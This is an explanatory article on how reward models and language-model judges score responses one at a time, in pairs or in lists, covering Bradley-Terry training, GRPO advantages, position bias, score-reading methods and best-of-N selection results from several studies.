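# Pointwise and pairwise scoring for reward models, and whether showing several responses at once improves judgment

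## What it means to score a response alone, beside another, or in a list

A reward model estimates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models to train those systems and to choose among their outputs. A judge does similar work, but it is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate responses, and it gives its verdict as text. Either one can score a single response, compare two, or read a whole list of candidates at once. Seeing more responses at once sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, although many people would expect it to help because it is usually easier to say which of two essays is better than to grade one. The reasons have a lot to do with how each way of judging works.

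### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, had a model write 16 candidates for each test question and used each of 113 reward models to pick one.

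In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers also use scores to build training sets, by sampling many responses and keeping the high-scoring ones. Benchmarks score responses to evaluate chatbots. AlpacaEval, for example, has a judge compare a chatbot's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, and ranks chatbots by how often they win.

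The requirements for a reward model's scores depend on how they are used. Best-of-N selection only requires the best response to score highest, so the size of the winning score doesn't matter. Reinforcement learning requires the right order and usually also the right distances between scores. A data filter that keeps everything above 7 out of 10 has the strictest requirement, because a 7 has to mean roughly the same thing across prompts.

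Scalar reward models and judges also produce their scores differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how developers usually build a scalar reward model by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a single number. A judge still generates text, often an explanation followed by a score or choice that software extracts. When that verdict serves as a training reward, the judge is also called a generative reward model.

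### One prompt, judged three ways

Suppose a user asks: "How long should I boil an egg to get a soft yolk?" A language model offers four responses.

- **A:** "About six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water so that it stops cooking."
- **B:** "Six minutes."
- **C:** "Ten minutes at a rolling boil, then let it rest in cold water before you peel it."
- **D:** "Eggs are a good source of protein and keep for weeks in the fridge."

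**Pointwise scoring** means that the model scores each response without seeing the others. Suppose it gets a question and response A, and returns a 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. In a separate call that doesn't include A, it gets the same question and response B, and returns a 7. Scored the same way, C gets a 3 and D a 1. Any comparison happens afterwards, by sorting the four scores.

In **pairwise comparison**, the model sees two responses together. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish two forms of it. In pairwise ranking, the judge only names the better response, such as "A" when given A and C. In pairwise scoring, it gives both a score within the same prompt, such as 9 for A and 2 for C.

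The egg question shows why showing responses together might matter. Read alone, C looks like competent advice, and a careless judge might well give it an 8. The judge is less likely to accept it next to A, because one response gives six minutes and the other gives ten, so the judge can see that at least one is wrong and has a specific claim to check. But comparison can also mislead. B is correct, yet beside the fuller A it may look inadequate and lose points that it would have kept on its own. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the user wanted the best answer or a grade for each.

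In **listwise judging**, the judge sees three or more responses together and picks the best, ranks them or scores them all. With four responses, it gets the question and all four in one call and returns a ranking such as "A, B, C, D", with or without scores.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads a whole list of responses together with a written principle for judging them. Their instructions ask the model to score every response from 1 to 5 and then rank the responses from best to worst. In their published example, the user wants to know how to steal a games console and the principle favors gentle teasing. The four responses get scores of 1, 5, 2 and 4, but the model ranks the first response ahead of the third, which has a higher score. This happened even though the training procedure included a small reward for rankings that match the scores.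 The scores and ranking from a single call can therefore contradict each other, and anyone who uses them has to decide which to follow.

### Learning from comparisons and judging by comparison

A reward model's training data is easy to confuse with the input it receives when it scores. The model may be trained on comparisons between responses or on ratings of single responses. People often call a model "pairwise" because it was trained on comparisons, even though it scores each response alone.

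The standard case is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 and that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

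If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

To train a reward model this way, developers collect pairs in which a person or another model chose one response and rejected the other. The reward model scores the two separately, and the training procedure lowers the loss

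loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

averaged over all pairs. With 2.0 for the chosen response and 1.0 for the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is about 1.31. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already gets right with confidence hardly move it.

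A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs but scores pointwise. Only the training loss compares the two responses, and the network computes the score r(A) without B in its input. After training, the loss is no longer used, and the model takes one prompt and one response and returns a number.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a response in reward modeling is typically compared only once, with one other response. In the chatbot leaderboards where the same formula ranks whole models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. One comparison is far too little to estimate a separate strength for each response. The reward model can still score responses because it computes the score from features of the text, much as an analyst might rate a new football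 team from its players and budget before it has played a match. What the model learns from one pair therefore carries over to similar pairs.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both, for 102 and 101, still gives 0.73. Liu and colleagues note that the loss constrains relative differences but not absolute values. If every training pair shares a prompt, the loss doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare. This is harmless in best-of-N selection, where all candidates answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that optimizing responses only requires the right order, so any transformation of the scores that keeps the order will do. But a filter that applies one fixed threshold to every prompt needs scores that are comparable across prompts.

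Developers can also combine training data and judging formats in other ways. They can train a scalar model on single ratings by making it reproduce the number an annotator gave. AceMath RM, a reward model for mathematics in the survey by Liu and colleagues, learned from ranked lists of solutions but scores each solution alone. An off-the-shelf language model can compare two responses in its prompt without special training in comparison.

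When Yu and colleagues broke their lists into pairs for training, their model's accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. This is evidence that lists make good training material, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an already competent judge would do better with eight responses in view than with one.

### Counting calls and tokens

Scoring n responses pointwise takes n calls to the model. A round robin, which compares every pair of responses, takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or twice that if each pair appears in both orders. Scoring all the responses in one list takes a single call. For 8 responses, that is 8 calls pointwise, 28 for a round robin (56 with both orders), and 1 for a list.

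The number of calls is a poor measure of cost by itself, because a call with eight responses is much longer than a call with one. The bill depends on tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. If the question and instructions take 100 tokens and each response takes 500, a call with one response has 600 input tokens and a call with eight has 4,100.

| Way of judging 8 responses | Calls | Tokens read |
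|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 4,800 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 30,800 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 61,600 |
| One list | 1 | 4,100 |

Listwise judging takes slightly fewer input tokens than pointwise judging because the instructions appear only once, while the round robin takes six to thirteen times as many. In general, according to Yu and colleagues, tokens grow in proportion to n for pointwise and listwise judging and with the square of n for pairs. The judge's output adds to these totals. A scalar reward model writes nothing, but a judge that reasons at length before each verdict may write more than it reads, and the round robin repeats that reasoning in each of its 56 calls.

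The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, which becomes a problem in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, describes sampling 64 responses for every question. Comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons per question, or 4,032 in both orders, for about 144,000 questions.

Other designs need fewer calls. Comparing 7 of the 8 responses with the remaining one takes 7 calls, but the results then depend on which response is used as the reference. A knockout tournament also takes 7 calls and finds a winner without ranking the rest. For leaderboards, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a method close to binary search that places a new chatbot among M others after about log₂(M) matches instead of M.

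### Order effects and cycles

When a judge's prompt contains two responses, one has to come first, and that order alone can change the verdict. This is called position bias. For example, the judge may choose A when A comes first and B when B comes first. Pointwise scoring can't have this bias because each prompt contains only one response.

The usual remedy for a judge's bias toward one position is to run each pair in both orders and average the results, as Wang and colleagues do in all their pairwise tests. Suppose the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The average is 60%, a mild preference for A. If the judge returned only the name of the better response, A and B would get one vote each and the pair would tie. Averaging removes a constant bias toward one position, but it takes twice as many runs and can't recover what the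 judge missed about the responses because of that bias.

Averaging over every possible order quickly becomes impractical as lists grow, because four responses have 24 orders and eight have 40,320. A tester can instead shuffle the list or rotate it so that each response appears in each position once.

Another weakness of pairwise verdicts is that they can form a cycle, which leaves no best response. Each verdict comes from a separate call, so a judge might choose A over B for being more complete, B over C for being more accurate, and C over A for being shorter. Pointwise scores can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Pairwise scoring has the same problem as pairwise verdicts, since A may get a 9 beside one response and a 6 beside another. A single ranked list can't contain a cycle, although two lists with different members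 can still contradict each other.

To measure how common cycles are, Xu and colleagues had a judge compare answers from trios of chatbots to the AlpacaEval instructions, in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three verdicts were inconsistent with one another on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% however far apart they were. Position bias explained much of the inconsistency, but not all. These are old judges, and the gap between them suggests that stronger ones produce fewer cycles. The finding about close trios seems more likely to last, which is a problem because the candidates that one model samples for a prompt are often close in quality.

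The cycles mostly disappear over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates of 20 chatbots after averaging over both orders of presentation. They still got a better ranking from a round robin than from comparing each chatbot with a fixed baseline. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each chatbot a single strength, to the round-robin results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Because each candidate gets a single strength, the fitted ranking cannot contain a cycle. If A, B and C each beat one of the others and lose to one, all three get the same strength.

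Freedom from cycles is a modest virtue, however. A scalar reward model that gives longer responses higher scores, whatever they contain, is perfectly consistent.

### From scores to a training signal

Much of the interest in these formats comes from one training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Reinforcement learning needs some idea of what score to expect on a prompt, so that it can tell a good response from an easy question. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the language model itself, to predict it. GRPO has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score instead. Each response then gets an "advantage":

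advantage of a response = (its score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The egg responses have scores of 9, 7, 3 and 1. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3.16, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Some implementations use another common convention, which calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of responses, and get +1.10, +0.55, −0.55 and −1.10. Course material from the AI company Hugging Face uses this second convention. For eight responses, four right and four wrong, it gives advantages of +0.94 and −0.94, where the first convention would give exactly 1 and −1. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists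 the choice of convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

If all four responses get the same score, every difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All the advantages are then zero, and according to *F-GRPO* (2026), the group yields no learning signal, so the computing time used to write and score the responses is wasted.

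*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which every response gets the same score and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with differing scores. Adding this step to the rest of the recipe raised the model's result on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any single step. The rewards came from checking answers against a key, so groups tied because the model had got every answer right or every answer wrong. A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 can also produce ties among responses that differ in quality.

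Near-ties cause the opposite problem. If the scores are 8, 7, 7 and 7, the mean is 7.25, the standard deviation is only 0.43, and the response with the 8 gets an advantage of +1.73. That is more than response A got, even though A scored eight points higher than D. Dividing by a small standard deviation turns a one-point difference, which may be noise in the judge, into a large advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the remedies by what they do with the standard deviation. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would give the response with the 8 an advantage of +0.75 and response A an advantage of +4.

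GRPO can also use pairwise verdicts, for instance by taking each response's number of wins in a round robin as its reward. If A beats everyone, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The order is the same as before, but the wide gap between the two correct responses and the two bad ones is gone because win counts leave out the margin of each win. A judge that scores both responses in each pair would keep some information about the margins.

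GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect, as with the Bradley-Terry loss. *DeepSeekMath* emphasizes that a method using only relative scores suits reward models trained on comparisons. Even when a reward model scores each response alone, GRPO compares the responses afterward through this subtraction.

### How the tests keep score

Most tests of judges use pairs of responses where people have already decided which one is better. **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs that the judge gets right, with a tie counted as half right, as in the scheme that Wang and colleagues use. Guessing gives 50%, and so does calling every pair a tie. To apply the same rule to a pointwise judge, the tester compares its scores for the two responses and treats equal scores as a tie.

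When a tie counts as half correct, two judges can have the same accuracy but make different numbers of errors. A judge with 70 correct verdicts, 20 ties and 10 errors out of 100 has an accuracy of 80%, as does one with 80 correct verdicts, no ties and 20 errors. They may behave quite differently as sources of training rewards, so it helps to know the **tie rate**, the share of pairs to which the judge gives equal scores.

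**Best-of-4 accuracy** is the share of prompts for which the judge ranks the one correct response above three incorrect ones. Chance level is 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because a lower chance level makes it easier to tell weak judges from guessing. When a judge rates the four responses separately and the correct one ties for the top score, the judge gets partial credit of 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie.

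Accuracy on pairs is not directly comparable to accuracy on best-of-4 items, where a judge must prefer the correct response to each of three others. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would get 73% of best-of-4 items right if its errors were independent. Errors are rarely independent, because a correct response that looks bad tends to be judged worse than all three others, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 73% and 90%.

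**Agreement under reversal** is the share of pairs for which the same response wins in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response has an agreement of 0% and an accuracy of 50% averaged over both orders. Xu and colleagues found that agreement was higher when the compared chatbots differed more in quality, so low agreement may be due to hard pairs as much as to a poor judge. High agreement doesn't prove that a judge is good either, since a judge that always picks the longer response has an agreement of 100%.

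## Four judge models tested on the same answers, one at a time and in pairs

Wang and colleagues gave four judges the same answers and changed only how many answers each judge saw at once, which isolates the effect of the judging format. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and Prometheus-2-7B, which its developers trained specifically to evaluate other models' answers. The last three are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. All four date from 2024 and current judges are much stronger, so the differences between formats are more informative than the accuracies.

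Wang and colleagues tested the judges on two collections of answer pairs. RewardBench, the predecessor of REWARDBENCH 2, has 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Its overall score is the average of the four category accuracies. MT-Bench has two-turn conversations on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, with verdicts from human judges. For MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on only the 1,132 of its 1,814 pairs where all the human judges preferred the same answer.

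Each judge used pointwise scoring, pairwise scoring and pairwise ranking, with scores from 1 to 9. It used each method twice, once with a short written explanation before the verdict and once without.

### Two ways to read a score

When a language model gives a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the tokens "1" to "9". Most software takes the most likely token, which is the **mode** of the distribution. The alternative is the **mean**, which is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability.

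Suppose a careless judge reads two of the answers to the egg question separately: A, which recommends six minutes, and C, which recommends ten.

| | P(5) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (six minutes) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.3 |
| C (ten minutes) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 7.4 |

Both answers score 8 under the mode, so they tie, but A wins by 0.9 under the mean. The judge put 40% of its probability for C on scores below 8, which the mode ignores. *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on contradictory verdicts from judges, makes the general point that the mode maps different distributions to the same score. This happens often on a coarse scale, because answers of differing quality have to share a few whole numbers. The mean can fall anywhere between 1 and 9, so exact ties are rare.

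In pointwise scoring, almost all of the accuracy gained by using the mean instead of the mode comes from breaking ties. Without written explanations, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. A tie counts as half correct, but on those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. For GPT-4o, a 22-point gain on 17% of pairs adds about 3.7 points to overall accuracy, which rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% with the mode to 88.0% with the mean. The same calculation accounts for about 6.7 of Llama's 7.1-point gain. Where the modes didn't tie, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate.

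A finer scale did little to improve results from the mode. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose slightly, to 20%, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Judges favor round numbers. In one setting, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of 5 a probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to it 0.002. Rounding the mean to a whole number worked much better on the longer scale, where GPT-4o's ties fell from 16% to 3%.

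### What a second answer changed

These are the accuracies with the mean and without written explanations, in percent:

| Judge | RewardBench: pointwise | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking | MT-Bench: pointwise | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 83.2 | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 76.8 | 68.6 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 71.0 | 59.1 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
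| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 33.4 |

On RewardBench, GPT-4o did best when it only had to pick the better answer, while the small judges did best with one answer at a time. Llama's accuracy fell by more than ten points when it had to pick the better answer. Pairs worked better on MT-Bench, where scoring both answers together raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 6.4.

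GPT-4o's RewardBench totals for pointwise and pairwise scoring are nearly equal, but the categories moved in opposite directions:

| GPT-4o on RewardBench | Pointwise | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Chat Hard | 79.8 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| Safety | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.8 |
| Reasoning | 88.0 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The Reasoning pairs come from mathematics and programming. When two solutions differ at a step, the judge can tell which step to check, much as the difference between six and ten minutes helps in the egg example. This may be why comparison helped. In Chat Hard, many of the worse answers look attractive, and GPT-4o scored nine points lower with pairwise scoring than with pointwise scoring.

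Pairwise ranking lost almost nothing on Chat Hard, although GPT-4o saw the same two answers as when it gave both a score. The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. The ranking prompt told the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, and the scoring prompt had no such sentence. Many Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that an answer hasn't followed instructions. Naming a winner instead of giving two scores may therefore not account for the whole nine-point difference.

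### Whether comparison needs a stronger judge

Wang and colleagues think that the small judges did poorly in pairs because using the extra context takes a more powerful judge. Their measurements of position bias fit this. When they swapped the two RewardBench answers, Llama's ranking verdict shifted by 0.329 on average and GPT-4o's by 0.087. A judge whose verdicts depend as much on order as Llama's will often miss a real difference in quality. They also checked trios of MT-Bench answers for inconsistent preferences. With the mode, Llama's verdicts contradicted one another in 21.8% of trios and GPT-4o's in 2.2%.

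In the same tables, however, weaker judges sometimes gained more than GPT-4o from scoring two answers together. Mistral, the least accurate judge in pointwise scoring, did so on MT-Bench, and Llama did so on Reasoning, where it gained 5.7 points. All four judges lost between 9 and 14 points on Chat Hard when they scored answers together, so a second answer could evidently mislead GPT-4o too.

The small judges did especially poorly when they had to name a winner with a bare symbol and no explanation first. Prometheus was right on only 33.4% of MT-Bench pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A constant position bias can't explain this, since averaging over both orders removes it. The judge must have rated the worse answers higher or given the wrong symbol for the answer it rated higher, and the second seems more likely. The same judge reached 75.4% after writing an explanation and 80.9% when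 it gave two scores without an explanation, so its problem was mostly with the form of the verdict.

So the "stronger judge" explanation seems about right for pairwise ranking but too broad for comparison in general. The test had only one strong judge, which differed from the others in maker and training as well as strength. The small judges also got a slightly different ranking prompt because they often failed to follow the original format.

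### Why a written explanation can hurt

In pointwise scoring with the mean, the judges mostly did worse when they wrote an explanation before giving a score. Leaving out the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points on average across the four judges. With the mode, the gain was only 1.4 points.

The reason seems to be the spread of the scores. On the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's score distribution had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Once the judge has written that an answer is clear and accurate, a high score follows almost automatically. The judge might easily have written a different explanation, but the scores that follow a single explanation don't reflect that uncertainty. With so little spread, the mean ends up close to the mode.

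Nearly all of this gain came from the small judges, since GPT-4o's pointwise accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The small judges needed the explanation in pairwise ranking, as the Prometheus results showed. Wang and colleagues tried only one style of prompt, which asked for a short explanation, so their result provides little evidence about current judges trained to reason at length. Sampling several explanations and averaging the scores might restore some of the lost spread, but they didn't test that.

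### Six or seven answers in one list

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o all six MT-Bench answers to a prompt at once and asked for a ranking. They then broke each ranking into pairs so that the accuracy could be compared with the earlier figures. GPT-4o got 86.8% of pairs right with the mode and 85.9% with the mean, about the same as when it saw two answers at a time and around three points more than when it saw one. Ranking the full list took a small fraction of the calls needed for pairwise judging, since six answers make 15 pairs, or 30 calls when each pair is judged in both orders.

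Another prompt asked GPT-4o to give a verdict on every pair before writing the list, which lowered accuracy to 83.7%. The direct list had the strongest position bias, in favor of earlier answers, but the bias was small.

The mode was as accurate as the mean in these lists. This is expected if the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties, because the prompt required a complete order, which ruled out ties.

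Results on two other datasets are less informative. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small errors, the direct list got 69.9% of pairs right, but there is no pointwise result to compare it with. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, it got 86.1%, but GPT-4o was both the judge and the source of the reference verdicts, so this score mostly measures its agreement with itself.

### Finer scales for search results

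The same question arises when a search engine uses a language model to sort documents by relevance. Researchers there have largely concluded that models rank lists better than they score single documents. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier tests had put pointwise scoring at a disadvantage by allowing only two labels, "relevant" and "not relevant", which leaves most documents in a list of 100 tied.

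For each query, a model scored each of the top 100 keyword search results alone, on scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 points. For comparison, it also ranked the same documents in overlapping lists of 20. The measure was NDCG@10, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten.

GPT-4o's average result over ten public datasets rose from 0.527 with a two-point scale to 0.571 with an eleven-point scale. Listwise ranking got 0.585, so the finer scale closed about three quarters of the gap between the two-point scale and listwise ranking. Across four models and ten datasets, listwise ranking was significantly better than the eleven-point scale in only 9 of 40 combinations, all on the same three datasets. Listwise ranking also used about 3.4 times as many tokens, because the lists overlapped and the model went over part of the ranking again.

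Godfrey and colleagues used the mode for every score because some providers didn't give full access to token probabilities. Pointwise scoring might have come even closer if they had used the mean.

Listwise ranking did better, however, for all three models tested on two new datasets that Godfrey and colleagues built from 334 queries about US tax law. They built these because the public datasets are old enough for the models to have seen them in training, and a model that remembers which documents are relevant will do well in any format. The lead was small for GPT-4o, at 0.645 against 0.619 on full documents, and larger for Llama-3.1-405B, at 0.626 against 0.564. This is a good reason not to treat the public results as proof that the formats are equal. Seeing the competing documents seems to help somewhat even when the scoring scale is finer.

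The lists were less useful for producing grades. When the model both ranked and scored a list, its scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents significantly better than pointwise scores did in 10 of the 40 combinations, and significantly worse in at least 15.

### The numbers printed on the scale

Newer work confirms that single-answer scores cluster together. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each. Even the most consistent judges repeated their most common score for an answer only 70–80% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs tied. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%. A more recent judge, GPT-5, gave identical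 scores to 67% of pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026).

Using the mean doesn't improve every model's judgments. Averaged over ten benchmarks, it raised the Llama model's pairwise accuracy from 76% to 80% but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. A small classifier trained on Qwen3's internal activations reached 78%, so the activations contained useful information that the model's output probabilities distorted. The mean failed completely with Prometheus because that model didn't answer with a bare number. It had worked with Prometheus for Wang and colleagues, probably because they wrote the start of the model's reply and left only the score to fill in. The mean is therefore worth checking against some human verdicts before use.

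No single scale works best everywhere. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each range agreed best with human ratings in at least one combination, and the mean beat the mode in most combinations. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with 12 human raters and found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. Every scale allowed fractions, so this finding is about the range of numbers and doesn't favor coarse scores. It is also about whether judges and people give the same grade, which matters for a fixed threshold but much less for picking the better of two answers.

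The scoring range can shift grades even when the judge's assessment of the answer presumably hasn't changed. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade identical answers on many scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top mark in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it stuck to a round number near the top, most often giving 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100.

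Stronger judges generally gave more consistent scores when the scale changed. Switching from a normal scale to an awkward one moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's converted scores by more than 10 points out of 100, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Yet Llama was quite consistent about which of two answers was better. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of possible scores from 9 to 99, only about 4% of its verdicts changed using the mean score, compared with about 20% using the mode.

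### How much of the benefit comes from the reading

The tests by Wang and colleagues make it possible to put a rough number on this. The table gives the accuracy of pairwise scoring minus that of pointwise scoring, in percentage points and without written explanations:

| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.4 | −0.4 | +6.0 | +3.6 |
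| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.0 | −2.5 | +10.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +6.2 | −1.1 | +13.6 | +6.4 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | +2.7 | −4.4 | +7.3 | −0.7 |

When scores are read in the usual way, showing two answers together appears to help every judge on both tests. When the mean is used instead, pairwise scoring does slightly worse than pointwise scoring on RewardBench for all four judges. On MT-Bench, its average advantage shrinks from 9.4 points to 2.3, and only GPT-4o and Mistral keep a clear gain. For GPT-4o's pairwise ranking, the lead over pointwise scoring falls from 5.7 to 2.5 points on RewardBench and from 5.1 to 2.7 on MT-Bench. So about half of GPT-4o's apparent benefit from naming a winner came from how the scores were read, and for pairwise scoring the share was usually larger.

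These figures may slightly understate how well pairwise scoring works. In pairwise scoring, the judge writes the two scores in sequence, and the second depends on the first. Wang and colleagues fixed the first score at its most likely value and used the full probability distribution only for the second. For pointwise scoring, they used the full distribution for both answers.

They may also overstate the value of breaking ties, since every pair had a known winner and a judge always lost half a point for a tie. In practice, two answers can be equally good. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as lost information when people agree on which answer is better, and as a correct verdict when people don't favor either one. Forcing a choice between equally good answers can produce noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of answers average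 scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When the models saw both answers together, they still picked winners, and often picked differently when asked again.

If a developer can see a judge's token probabilities, the mean makes sense to try first because it needs no more calls than pointwise scoring. If the provider hides the probabilities, pairwise comparison can recover some of the same information from the judge's text alone.

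## GPT-5 choosing among chatbot answers, in pairs and in fours

Wang and colleagues counted how often a judge picks the better of two answers. A developer who uses best-of-N selection wants to know how much better the chosen answer is than one picked at random. Eddie Landesberg measured this in the 2026 paper *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and four candidate answers to each. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was chosen. Each answer also had a reference score, which stood in for its true quality.

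The candidate answers were hard to tell apart. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same collection. Two of the four sets came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same instructions, so they differ only through random sampling. The third came from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Landesberg kept a fifth set, from a model told to confuse and mislead users, out of the main test.

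### Agreement across prompts and within them

Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

To see how the two can differ, suppose one prompt asks how to boil an egg and another asks for a proof that few chatbots can manage. The egg answers deserve between 88 and 92 points, and the attempted proofs between 38 and 42. If a judge gives every egg answer 90 and every proof 40, its scores will correlate almost perfectly with the right ones. But the judge is useless for best-of-N selection, because it gives all answers to the same prompt the same score.

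In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The remaining 19% and 26% came from differences between answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore has a weight of √(0.19 × 0.26), or 0.22, in the overall correlation, and contributes about 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06 of the total of 0.47. A judge that couldn't tell answers to the same prompt apart could still have reached 0.41.

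The overall figure is fine for other purposes, such as comparing chatbots. When Landesberg and Narayan averaged a cheap judge's raw scores over hundreds or thousands of prompts, they got two chatbots in the right order 90.9% of the time. That figure overstates the judge's ability, since four of the ten possible pairings included the chatbot told to mislead. Still, averaging tends to cancel errors on individual answers, which can't happen when the judge has to choose one answer to one prompt.

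The difference between the two correlations also depends on the prompts. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems, where each answer was either right or wrong and 70% of the reference variance lay within prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. These were much closer together, but the judge was still not very good at choosing among answers.

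### Recovery

Landesberg's main measure is **recovery**, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's choices achieve:

recovery = (value of the judge's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

A judge that always finds the best candidate has a recovery of 100%, and random picking gives 0%.

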